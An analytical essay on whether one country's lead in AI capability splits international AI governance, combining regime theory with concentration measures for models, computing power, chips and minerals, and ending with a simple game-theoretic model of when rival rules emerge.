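# Does concentrated AI capability in one country fragment global AI governance norms?

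## What do "concentrated capability" and "fragmented norms" mean?

International AI governance is the collection of treaties, declarations, standards and informal expectations that states use to try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of its texts date from 2019 or later, and the first binding treaty among them opened for signature in September 2024. Over the same period, the ability to build the most advanced systems has become concentrated in very few places. Companies in the United States lead, and Chinese companies follow closely. One causal claim linking these developments is that when one country has most of the world's advanced AI capability, states stop agreeing on common rules for AI and build rival ones.

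It is easy to count the wrong things as evidence for the claim, because a new international body may compete with existing ones or usefully add to them, and a company's technology does not automatically belong to its government.

### Norms, regimes and regime complexes

According to Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), scholars generally agree that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm need not be law, but people feel obliged to justify departing from it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which kept explaining why it had to go on using landmines in South Korea. Without an emerging norm against mines, it would have had nothing to explain. A state that breaks a norm can therefore confirm that the norm exists by making excuses. Norms also vary in strength, and some hold in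 one region but not worldwide.

In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that lead states to expect much the same of one another on a given issue. Applied to AI, "advanced systems can cause serious harm" would be a principle, and "developers ought to test for that harm before release" would be a norm. A list of required tests would be a rule, and a vote of member states on changing the list would be a procedure. For Krasner, the principles and norms define the regime, so states could revise the list and keep the same regime, but if they dropped the duty to test, they would have left it for a different regime or for none.

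People can look at the same change and disagree about which of these has happened. Krasner's example is the trade regime of the 1970s, which began to allow special treatment for poor countries although one of its basic norms was equal treatment for all. Rich countries called this a temporary exception within the regime, while spokesmen for the poor countries saw redistribution replacing equal treatment as a norm. Such disagreements are a reason to be cautious about saying that the rules for AI have "split".

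Most sizeable issues now fall under several regimes at once. *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) calls such an arrangement a regime complex, which it defines as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". It examines the ownership of seeds and plant genes, over which five international institutions had a say but none had final authority. Raustiala and Victor expected states to go forum shopping, taking an issue to whichever body was most likely to favour them. They also expected the rules to contradict each other where the regimes met, so that negotiators would resort to broad wording and leave the details to whoever had to apply it.

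AI governance looks much the same. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that no single organisation would take charge of it, and none has. The main bodies and texts are these:

- The OECD AI Principles are non-binding guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy states, adopted in 2019.
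- The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is a non-binding text that all 193 members of the UN's educational and cultural agency adopted in 2021.
- The UN scientific panel on AI and the UN dialogue on AI governance, one for experts and one for governments, both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024.
- The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, drawn up by a 46-state human rights organisation that is separate from the European Union.
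- The AI summits are a series of meetings of governments and companies that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and has since moved between host countries.

### When many institutions amount to a split

A list like that does not yet show disagreement. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) observe that every area of world politics is fragmented to some degree. In a perfectly unified area, every relevant country would be subject to the same rules, take part in the same decision-making procedures and support the same core commitments, and they could hardly find an example. They therefore classify an area's fragmentation by how closely its institutions are connected, whether its core norms conflict, and which states support which institutions.

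| Type | Institutions | Core norms | States | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | One core body, with others closely tied to it | Integrated | All relevant states support the same bodies | The UN panel and dialogue |
| Cooperative | Core bodies, with others loosely tied to them | Not in conflict | Some stay outside but cooperate | The US and Chinese resolutions at the UN |
| Conflictive | Separate and largely unrelated | In conflict | Major states back different bodies | Autonomous weapons |

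Their model of synergistic fragmentation is the protection of the ozone layer. It rests on a convention, a protocol and later amendments, each with a somewhat different membership, but these work as one system because every amendment belongs to the same overall framework. The UN panel and dialogue have a similar form, since they share a founding text and a parent body with nearly universal membership. The resemblance is loose, however, because they lack the detailed common principles that made the ozone system effective.

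The example of cooperative fragmentation is better. The United States and China each brought a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly, and each supported the other's (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*). The two rivals sponsored separate texts but did not treat them as incompatible.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, come closest to the conflictive type. Norms clash because campaigners and some states want a ban, which states with a technological lead have broadly opposed. The institutions would separate too if the ban's supporters carried out their threat to leave the existing UN talks and write their own treaty, as opponents of landmines did in the 1990s. The civilian candidates are WAICO, an AI organisation that China promotes, and Pax Silica, a US-led grouping on AI supply chains, but their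 separate memberships amount to a conflict only if their rules also clash.

The types can coexist. Biermann and colleagues found all three in climate policy, which they classed as cooperative overall. The conflictive part came from bodies such as the Asia-Pacific Partnership of 2005. In their reading, the United States backed the Partnership precisely because the UN climate regime already existed. A count of climate institutions would not have distinguished the Partnership from a carbon-market working group.

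### Membership, content and compliance

States can divide over which institutions they join, what the rules require, or whether they obey them. The Council of Europe convention shows that these three kinds of division can differ widely within a single treaty.

Many states helped negotiate the convention or have signed it. The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated it with the European Union and 11 non-member states, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The Irish Tech News list of first signatories includes the United States, Britain and Israel, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories by mid-June 2026. China is not among the parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Signing also commits a state to less than ratifying, the step by which it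 accepts a treaty as binding. The European Union ratified in May 2026, but the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, including three by Council members.

States that belong to the same treaty can still hold their AI companies to different rules, a difference that a map of signatures would not show. Article 3 obliges every party to address the risks that private companies create, but lets each choose between applying the convention's own obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine has declared that it will take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

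Compliance is a separate matter, because the claim about concentration is mainly about membership and content. Not every broken promise is evidence for it. Krasner writes that a regime weakens when practice drifts from its norms, and he compares two violations of the rules that protect diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats hide what they do, which leaves the norm intact. Groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval challenged the norm openly. Secret cheating on an AI agreement would be like the spies' violation. It would be bad for safety, but it would not show that states had adopted rival norms.

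### One institution or many?

Whether fragmentation does harm is a separate and older debate. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the fullest early treatment of it for AI, and looks for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and security institutions.

They cite power and cost as arguments for a single body. The World Trade Organization became so powerful that the drafters of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. Environmental policy has no such central body, and this led to a contradiction. The ozone treaty encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Separate institutions also mean more meetings, and poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to attend them all.

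Delay and rigidity are the arguments against a single body. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Central bodies also face a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules keep powerful states out and loose rules achieve little. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

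Cihon and colleagues do not decide whether forum shopping and policy coordination favor a central body or fragmentation, since each could support either. Moving the landmine question to a new forum produced a ban. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then into the trade regime, and got what they wanted despite developing countries' protests. They note that the United States has made most of the successful moves of this kind. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be worth having, that a badly designed one would be worse than fragmentation, and that meanwhile someone should monitor whether the existing bodies contradict or complement each other.

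Later writers have mostly favored many institutions rather than one. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an agency for superintelligence modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea, but by March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described the search for a single solution as having faded. Kerry and colleagues go further and praise duplication, comparing AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one fails. The comparison works well for tasks such as scientific assessment, where a second report does no harm, but less well for binding rules, since a company cannot obey two laws that demand opposite things.

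Biermann and colleagues also warn against expecting other states to follow once a few like-minded ones have started. Western countries negotiated the ozone protocol quickly, but two years later, only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined among the 13 developing countries where use of the damaging chemicals was rising fastest. China and India agreed to ratify only after substantial changes to the treaty's structure.

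### Capability in one jurisdiction

AI capability means the strongest models a country's developers can build and run, along with the chips, computing power, money and skills behind them. Private firms own most of it, so saying that it is concentrated in one country is a claim about legal control. A government can have extensive legal control over capability it doesn't own.

A government can require licenses, as the United States does for exports of advanced chips. It can impose restrictions, as China did in 2023 with rules that limit what chatbots may produce, including on "subversion of state power". It can also compel companies to disclose information. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. His successor revoked the order in January 2025, though the government's legal power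 over the companies had not changed. A government may instead ask for voluntary commitments, which seven leading companies gave the White House a few months before Biden's order.

States also have the most influence in AI diplomacy. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and civil society take part in most AI forums but that states remain decisive in setting agendas, negotiating and implementing non-binding commitments. This finding about diplomacy does not settle who would prevail if a government and a large AI company clashed over the technology itself. Legal control is also incomplete, because once a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, people abroad can run it whatever the home government later decides. Capability concentration, the extent to which AI capability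 lies within one country's legal control, is therefore always a matter of degree.

### The claim and its rivals

*Institutional Fragmentation*, a review of the research on regime complexes, suggests that scholars have slowed their own progress by confusing whether fragmentation is good with what produces it. The claim here is about what produces it. Let *C* stand for capability concentration and *S* for the extent to which states, including the leading one, set norms together. The claim is that *S* falls as *C* rises, other things being equal.

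Under one rival hypothesis, concentration unifies norms, because a dominant country can pay for institutions and draw others into them. Cihon and colleagues mention that the United States expressly supported the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and later the World Trade Organization, though they add that these bodies may simply have given American power an institutional form.

The other rival explanation is that *C* makes no difference. States might divide over AI because they disagree about the role of government, as they did over the internet. There, the Carnegie Endowment distinguishes an American approach that favours markets, a European one that favours rights and a Chinese one that favours state control. Or states might need many institutions because AI is used in fields from medicine to warfare. In either case, the rules would look much as they do now even if the best laboratories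 were spread over ten countries.

Cihon and colleagues come close to the original claim when they write, drawing on earlier legal scholarship, that central regimes for new technologies are hard to build where a few states hold clearly unequal stakes. Because they refer to a few states rather than one, their remark would apply equally to a world with two leaders. They also name a second obstacle, the gap in expertise among states and between states and industry.

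Finding concentrated capability and divided rules at the same time fits the claim, but it cannot decide between these positions because the division could have other causes. More useful evidence is whether states cooperated more when capability was more evenly spread, and whether they divide most on the issues where the leader's advantage is greatest. Both tests require a value for *C*, and it is not obvious that this value is high, since China is close behind the United States.

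## How concentrated is AI capability in one country today?

American developers release roughly half of the world's leading AI models, data centres in the United States hold nearly three-quarters of the computing power, and factories in Taiwan make almost all of the most advanced chips. The United States can therefore look closely matched, dominant or dependent, according to which of these one measures.

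### Models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain. Staff at the research organisation Epoch AI selected the models for technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts. A model belongs to a country if at least one of its authors works at an institution there, so a joint project can appear twice. Each model counts equally, regardless of its capability.

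The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) turns such a list into one number. Economists square each participant's share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The result runs from near 0, when there are many tiny participants, to 1, when there is only one. Of the 89 models listed, the United States has 56.2%, China 33.7%, South Korea 5.6% and the other four 1.1% each, which gives

0.562² + 0.337² + 0.056² + 4 × 0.011² ≈ 0.43

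Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal participants that would produce the same value, here about 2.3. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18, but they set that threshold for firms, and far fewer countries than firms could plausibly compete.

The HHI is of little use here without the leading country's share, because the claim about concentration is about one country's lead, and the index can be nearly the same with or without one. Two countries with half the models each would score 0.50, while one country with 70% and thirty others with 1% each would score 0.49.

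Which country leads can also depend on the sample. Akimitsu's (2026) study of the AI supply chain, *Artificial Intelligence*, also uses Epoch AI's data, but includes 164 models for 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of them and American organisations 68. Those counts give an HHI of about 0.40, close to the figure from the Stanford list, but with China in front. The shorter, hand-picked Stanford list is probably the better guide to who builds the strongest models, and the longer one to who releases the most.

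Akimitsu reports that the index by country rose from 0.30 in 2023 to 0.40 in 2025 and 0.55 in 2026. The size of this rise is uncertain because more than half of it comes from the 2026 figure, which is based on 23 models from a partial year and which Akimitsu labels provisional.

China's lead is larger in one measure of use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 and American developers' models 33%, according to Akimitsu. But OpenRouter is a single platform, and its figures exclude everyone who buys directly from a developer. China's six leading AI firms, however, earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

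### Computing power, by location and by owner

The American lead is much clearer in computing power. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That gives an HHI of 0.53 to 0.56, depending on how the remaining 18% is split among other countries. Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters in May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's infrastructure is opaque.

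Both of these estimates assign chips to the country where they are located. Another method is to assign them to the home country of the company that owns them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This share is a minimum for American ownership because it leaves out smaller American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave.

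The two methods give similar American shares today, but they can assign the same data centre to different countries. One that Microsoft runs in Malaysia is Malaysian by location and American by ownership. If a Chinese company rents the chips inside, neither method counts them as Chinese. Epoch AI notes that such rentals are generally legal under American export controls. Legal control of the data centre is split, because Malaysia can regulate the site and Washington can give orders to Microsoft.

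A country's measured share also depends on the unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses H100-equivalents, which are the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expresses the same ownership data in gigawatts of electricity and puts China's share at about 11%. Measuring by electricity gives a larger share to countries with less efficient chips.

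The largest known gap in the ownership data is that they exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all Chinese computing power. A large volume is plausible because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the median is right, China had about 2 million of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI reports for the world, or 12%. The low and high smuggling estimates give shares of 9% and 17%, and even the higher share leaves China far behind.

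A country's AI capability depends more on the size of its data centres than on their number. Stanford HAI lists 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in Britain and 449 in China, but warns that these counts ignore size. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate.

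### Money and people

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, more than 23 times the $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI. The United States received 83% of the world total and China under 4%, based on the total of $344.7 billion in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, a secondary account of the same survey.

These figures exclude much of what the Chinese state spends. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* cites Stanford HAI's estimate that state funds have put about $184 billion into Chinese AI companies since 2000. Including this money narrows the American advantage but does not come close to removing it. Spread evenly, it would be about $7 billion a year, which would reduce the advantage from 23 times to about 15. The spending was probably uneven, so the advantage in any recent year could be smaller.

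AI talent is the hardest part of capability to compare, because the best count leaves out China. Stanford HAI finds 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, but without China these figures can't be turned into world shares. Publication and patent figures suggest that the omission is serious. Chinese work made up 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, and China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, against 12% for the United States. American patents are cited more, though, with 52% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

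### Chips and the chokepoints behind them

American companies dominate chip design. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, the main Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

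Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and although its US expansion began operating in 2025, Taiwan still has 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips. TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The fast memory beside each processor comes from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron.

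Akimitsu compares all these steps on one scale, the HHI, using the shares of firms or countries at each step from market trackers, industry bodies and the US Geological Survey. The study grades each figure by how directly its source measured it. Where a source lumps small producers together, Akimitsu leaves their squared shares out of the sum, so the result is a lower bound. The index is 0.11 for the use of models, 0.14 for cloud services, 0.42 for fast memory, 0.81 for the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, and 1.00 for ASML's machines. Further upstream are the minerals, most of which China refines. Their index is 0.62 for cobalt, 0.81 for rare earths, 0.86 for graphite and 0.98 for gallium. Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, while public attention stays on the models.

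The pattern is real but less tidy than that. Copper refining, far upstream, scores only 0.26. More importantly for a question about countries, the low figures at the start of the chain describe competition between firms, whereas the high figures at the end describe countries. Counting countries throughout makes models look much more concentrated from the outset, and the slope becomes gentler:

| What the figure counts | United States | China | Leader elsewhere | HHI by country |
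|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 56% | 34% | – | 0.43 |
| Wider sample of models, 2025 | 41% | 48% | – | about 0.40 |
| Activity on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 33% | 66% | – | 0.54 |
| AI computing power by location, since 2022 | 72% | 10% | – | 0.53–0.56 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | 83% | 4% | – | 0.69–0.71 |
| Advanced packaging, by firm's home country | – | – | Taiwan, 90% | at least 0.81 |
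| Most advanced logic chips | – | – | Taiwan, 92% | at least 0.85 |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | 0% | 0% | Netherlands, 100% | 1.00 |
| Gallium production, 2025 | 0% | 99% | – | 0.98 |

Different countries lead in different parts of the table. The United States leads in computing power and funding, countries friendly to it lead in machinery and manufacturing, and China leads in minerals.

The danger of a near-monopoly over a cheap material, as Akimitsu argues, is losing the material altogether, since a manufacturer that cannot get a material its chips require cannot make them at any price. Higher prices would do little harm. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by θ%, so if gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add about 0.1%. China put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned sales to the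 United States in 2024.

China's control over minerals need not last, because it comes from the country's refineries rather than its reserves. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite, and it refines 79% of the cobalt with barely 1% of the reserves. Western plants already refine aluminium ore on a large scale but recover almost none of the gallium it yields as a by-product. Other countries could therefore build their own supply, though this would take years. Akimitsu finds few good alternatives for rare-earth processing and tungsten.

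The United States also depends on other countries for its AI capability, but a disruption in chip supply would hurt China, its nearest rival, more. Epoch AI traced chips through the economy to model a disruption in Taiwan and a break in trade, and estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

### How far behind is China?

Judged by the quality of the best models, hardly at all. Stanford HAI considers the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", Quartz reports, with the lead changing hands repeatedly since early 2025. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. This percentage comes from scores of 1,503 and 1,464, which The Next Web (2026) gives, on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A percentage of such a score means little, because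 the scale has no natural zero. The difference of 39 points is easier to interpret. On the usual formula for ratings of this kind, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

That is a small lead in conversation. It may not carry over to long or specialised tasks, such as breaking into computer networks, where ordinary users' votes are poor evidence of capability.

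The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, a gap that can also be expressed as a lag. If the US stock grew 3.3-fold a year, which is Stanford HAI's estimate for the world since 2022, it was the size of China's present stock about 20 months ago. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives slower growth for the computing power of new chips, 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate the lag is 26 months. The lag can therefore lengthen when growth slows, even if the ratio between the two countries stays the same. Money cannot close the gap quickly. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that chip production now limits how fast anyone can build, and that new factories take years.

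China's short lag in models and long lag in chips have different consequences. If a Chinese laboratory matched the best American model tomorrow, Chinese companies would still have only a seventh of the chips. Other things equal, they could run only about a seventh as many copies of the model for customers, the army or further research. China would still have less power than the United States, but the United States would lose exclusive control of that level of capability. If the laboratory published the model's weights, third countries would have it too. The United States can therefore have far more chips than China and still have a very limited ability to decide who has access to a given level of capability.

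The United States is best described as the single leader in AI today, but its lead relies on companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which answer first to their own governments. China is also a leader in models, but the United States has seven times as much of the computing power needed to use them. In the claim about concentration, *C* is therefore high for computing power, at around 70%, and much lower for models, where the American share is between 41% and 56% and China may be ahead on some counts. If concentration does divide states, the effect should be stronger in disputes over access to chips than in disputes over the models themselves.

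## Why might one country's lead split the rules?

The American lead in computing power could divide states over AI in at least four ways. The United States might refuse common rules because it does well enough without them, or it might prefer many small forums where weaker states cannot join forces. Its power to cut off other countries' chip supplies might push them to make their own, and states that cannot change the existing institutions might found new ones. These effects partly work against each other, because a bigger lead makes it easier for the leading country to reject common rules but also leaves other countries with fewer resources to build a rival.

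### Going it alone

Gruber (2000) argues in *Ruling the World* that some states stay in voluntary arrangements that leave them worse off than before because other states have "go-it-alone power". The states that benefit from an arrangement would often keep benefiting if the others stayed out, so the others cannot restore the old situation by refusing to join. Suppose a country's trade is worth 5 to it before its neighbours form a bloc. Once the bloc exists, staying out is worth 2 and joining is worth 3. The country joins voluntarily but is 2 worse off than before the bloc formed. Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement.

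A state that can get most of what it wants alone has little reason to accept an agreement that also limits what it may do. In AI, the limits might be tests before release or inspections of data centres, and much of the burden would fall on a country whose companies are far ahead. As its lead grows, that country will tend to stay out of agreements or accept them only on easier terms, which leaves it under different rules from other countries. This assumes that acting alone serves the country's interests. A government needs no treaty to let its companies sell models and chips, but it cannot prevent an accident in another country's laboratory by acting alone.

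The argument also leaves open how other countries respond. In Gruber's account they join, which would leave the world with one set of rules on the leader's terms. The older expectation in international relations is that weaker states balance, or combine against the strongest. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join when the balance of power suggests that they should not, but disputes his explanation of why balancing has declined and institutions have multiplied. This doubt matters a good deal for AI because Gruber's cases involve countries on good terms with one another, and China's position towards the United States is very different from Canada's.

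### Many narrow forums

Weaker states greatly outnumber powerful ones, so they should do well wherever states vote. Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, argue that fragmentation stops them. Weak states differ more in wealth, institutions and geography than powerful states do, so they seldom agree on any single issue. Domestic legislators get around this problem by logrolling, or trading votes across issues. Suppose that 40 states out of 100 want help with computing power, another 40 want limits on military AI, and the remaining 20 oppose both. Each proposal alone gets 40 votes, but if the two groups trade votes, both proposals get 80. They can only trade if one assembly deals with both subjects.

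Powerful states can prevent such trades by keeping the subjects apart. Benvenisti and Downs describe four ways of doing so:

- They sign many narrow agreements in place of a few broad ones.
- They negotiate at one-off or infrequent meetings, where coalitions have little time to form.
- They avoid creating officials or judges with independent authority.
- They move to another forum, or threaten to, when the present one becomes too responsive to weaker states.

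Fragmentation also appeals to powerful states because it looks accidental, so nobody has to answer for it. Benvenisti and Downs accept that much of it was accidental after the Second World War, when the Allied governments dealt with problems as they came up and relied on specialised ministries, which produced specialised institutions. Yet the UN Charter required the specialised agencies to coordinate through the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the great powers did nothing to help.

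It is hard to tell whether a powerful state fragmented the rules deliberately. If the strategy works partly by looking accidental, a lack of visible planning isn't evidence either way, so the evidence has to come from cases where a powerful state moved an issue to another body just as weaker states were gaining ground. Weaker states have pushed back by seeking regular meetings, independent tribunals and links between agreements, and Benvenisti and Downs judge that this works at least intermittently. Their argument is also about powerful states in general, so two equally strong leaders could both behave this way. It explains why there are many bodies, but those bodies may have no conflicting norms.

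### Hubs, surveillance and cut-offs

The next route starts with companies. According to Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A bank that joins a payment network wants to reach as many other banks as possible, so it connects to the intermediary with the most connections, which makes that intermediary more attractive to the next bank. Hubs also learn more from the traffic they handle. Businesses build such networks for efficiency and profit, but the government with authority over a hub can use it to collect information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to deny others access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

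To control a hub, a government needs both jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. The European Union had potential leverage over SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international transfers, but had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. It therefore exercised control only when its members, prodded by the United States, agreed unanimously on sanctions. The United States could monitor SWIFT's users and cut them off if its allies went along. It could also monitor internet users, but it had no institutions for forcing its technology companies to cut others off.

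AI chips meet both conditions. Nvidia is under American jurisdiction, and export licensing lets the US government block a sale. But the chips depend on factories in Taiwan and lithography machines from the Netherlands, so other governments have to cooperate, which makes the position more like SWIFT than a purely American hub. AI models fit the conditions less well. Farrell and Newman observe that the oil market is hard to weaponise because it has many suppliers and no single point of control, and much the same is true of an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

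Using a hub against other countries gives them a reason to leave it. Farrell and Newman report that after the United States cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from its suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. When Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT in 2014, President Putin said that "our American friends are quite simply cutting the branch they are sitting on". Even so, states remain in a network as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and building an alternative takes a long time. Eight years after the ZTE cutoff, Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Farrell and Newman think a faster change would require American allies to leave, because European countries control important hubs themselves or could credibly build alternatives.

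This route has a gap, though, because a rival Chinese chip industry would not by itself create rival norms. Two countries can buy chips from different factories and still agree on what a developer should test before release. Separate supply would have to lead to separate rules, for instance because each side writes standards around its own products, or because neither depends on the other enough to care about its objections. Farrell and Newman suggest that a quarrel between Europe and the United States over sanctions could end in clashing standards, but their two case studies are about the use of hubs, and they offer no precise predictions about how rivals will respond.

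### Founding a rival institution

States that dislike an institution can use another institution against it instead of obeying it or acting alone. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, give three criteria for this: an institution with established rules exists, a dissatisfied coalition shifts its efforts to a different one, and the rules of the two conflict or differ significantly. Morse and Keohane call it regime shifting when the coalition moves to an existing body, and competitive regime creation when it founds a new one.

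They also explain how a rival institution becomes possible. The coalition first fails to change the existing institution from within. If the coalition has no alternative, the institution carries on as before. If it has one and can credibly threaten to use it, the institution should normally adapt, since it would otherwise lose authority. A rival therefore becomes possible when the threat is not believable, or when a member or official with a veto blocks the change anyway. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf's *Your Place or Mine?* models this as bargaining between a challenger, who threatens to found a new institution, and a defender, who can offer reforms to the old one. The challenger goes ahead when opposing interests have captured the old institution and the challenger's own public strongly wants a change.

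Surprisingly, their results show that expected support from third parties makes no difference to how likely a new institution is. This is probably because broad support strengthens the threat to create one, which leads to larger concessions. If this is right, the number of countries willing to join a Chinese AI organisation would be a poor guide to whether China founds one.

The standard example is from energy. In 2009 a group of countries founded the International Renewable Energy Agency, although they already belonged to the International Energy Agency, which had worked on renewables for decades. Van de Graaf (2013), in *Fragmentation in Global Energy Governance*, attributes this to domestic preferences and the older agency's capture. Faude and Parizek (2020), in *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, write that the founders, led by Germany, objected to an agency that favoured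 countries with strong fossil fuel and nuclear industries. These founders were wealthy insiders, whereas a country that the leader has shut out of a technology might lack the means to found an institution of its own.

Morse and Keohane regard state power as a major factor in whether a coalition has an outside option. So as one country's lead in AI grows, its outside option improves while everyone else's gets worse. The rules split only if the leader is strong enough to refuse shared rules and a challenger is strong enough to build alternatives.

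Even then, the rules may not conflict. Faude and Fuß find that the renewable energy agency's creation led to conflict between industrialised and industrialising countries, whereas the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016, ended up coordinating with the World Bank. AI also has no single established institution for a new body to challenge, except in particular areas such as the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Elsewhere, a new body may simply fill a gap.

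### A model with a tipping point

A small model shows how these arguments fit together. Let *L* be the leader's share of world AI capability minus the share of its nearest rival. For the United States it is about 0.22 if one counts the notable models of 2025 (56% against China's 34%) and 0.62 for computing power (72% against 10%). Let *G* be what the leader gains if all states follow common rules, *K* what it costs the leader to obey them, and *aL* its outside option, which grows with its lead. *K* includes only direct costs such as tests and inspections. The advantage that the leader would give up is already in *aL*, and adding it to *K* would count it twice. The leader joins if

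G − K > aL

and so its tipping point is

L* = (G − K) / a

If *G* is 8, *K* is 3 and *a* is 10, common rules are worth 5 to the leader, and it joins as long as *L* is below 0.5.

If the leader refuses, the other states, treated here as one player for simplicity, can follow it or found a rival. Following gives them access to the leader's technology, worth 10*L*, minus 5 for dependence, because the leader can watch them or cut them off. Founding a rival gives them rules of their own, worth 6, minus 3 for setting it up. They follow if 10*L* − 5 is more than 3, so *L* must be above 0.8.

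| Lead (*L*) | Leader: common rules | Leader: alone | Others: follow | Others: found a rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5 | 2.2 | – | – | Common rules |
| 0.62 | 5 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 3 | Rival rules |
| 0.90 | 5 | 9.0 | 4 | 3 | The leader's rules for all |

The payoffs are invented, so the table is no evidence that the United States will accept rules for models and refuse them for chips. The table is useful for its pattern, in which rival rules appear only for leads between 0.5 and 0.8. Below that range the leader wants an agreement, and above it the others would lose too much by staying out, which is Gruber's outcome. Hegemonic stability theory is more optimistic about dominant states and predicts that they will bear the burden of common rules. If the pattern holds, the original claim would be true only up to a point. Past that point there would again be one set of rules, written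 by the leader and accepted by the rest rather than set jointly.

Negotiators can try to keep the leader in by weakening the rules. If they cut *K* from 3 to 1 and nothing else changes, the tipping point rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and a leader with a lead of 0.62 joins. But weaker rules also achieve less. If *G* falls from 8 to 6 at the same time, common rules are still worth 5, and the same leader stays out.

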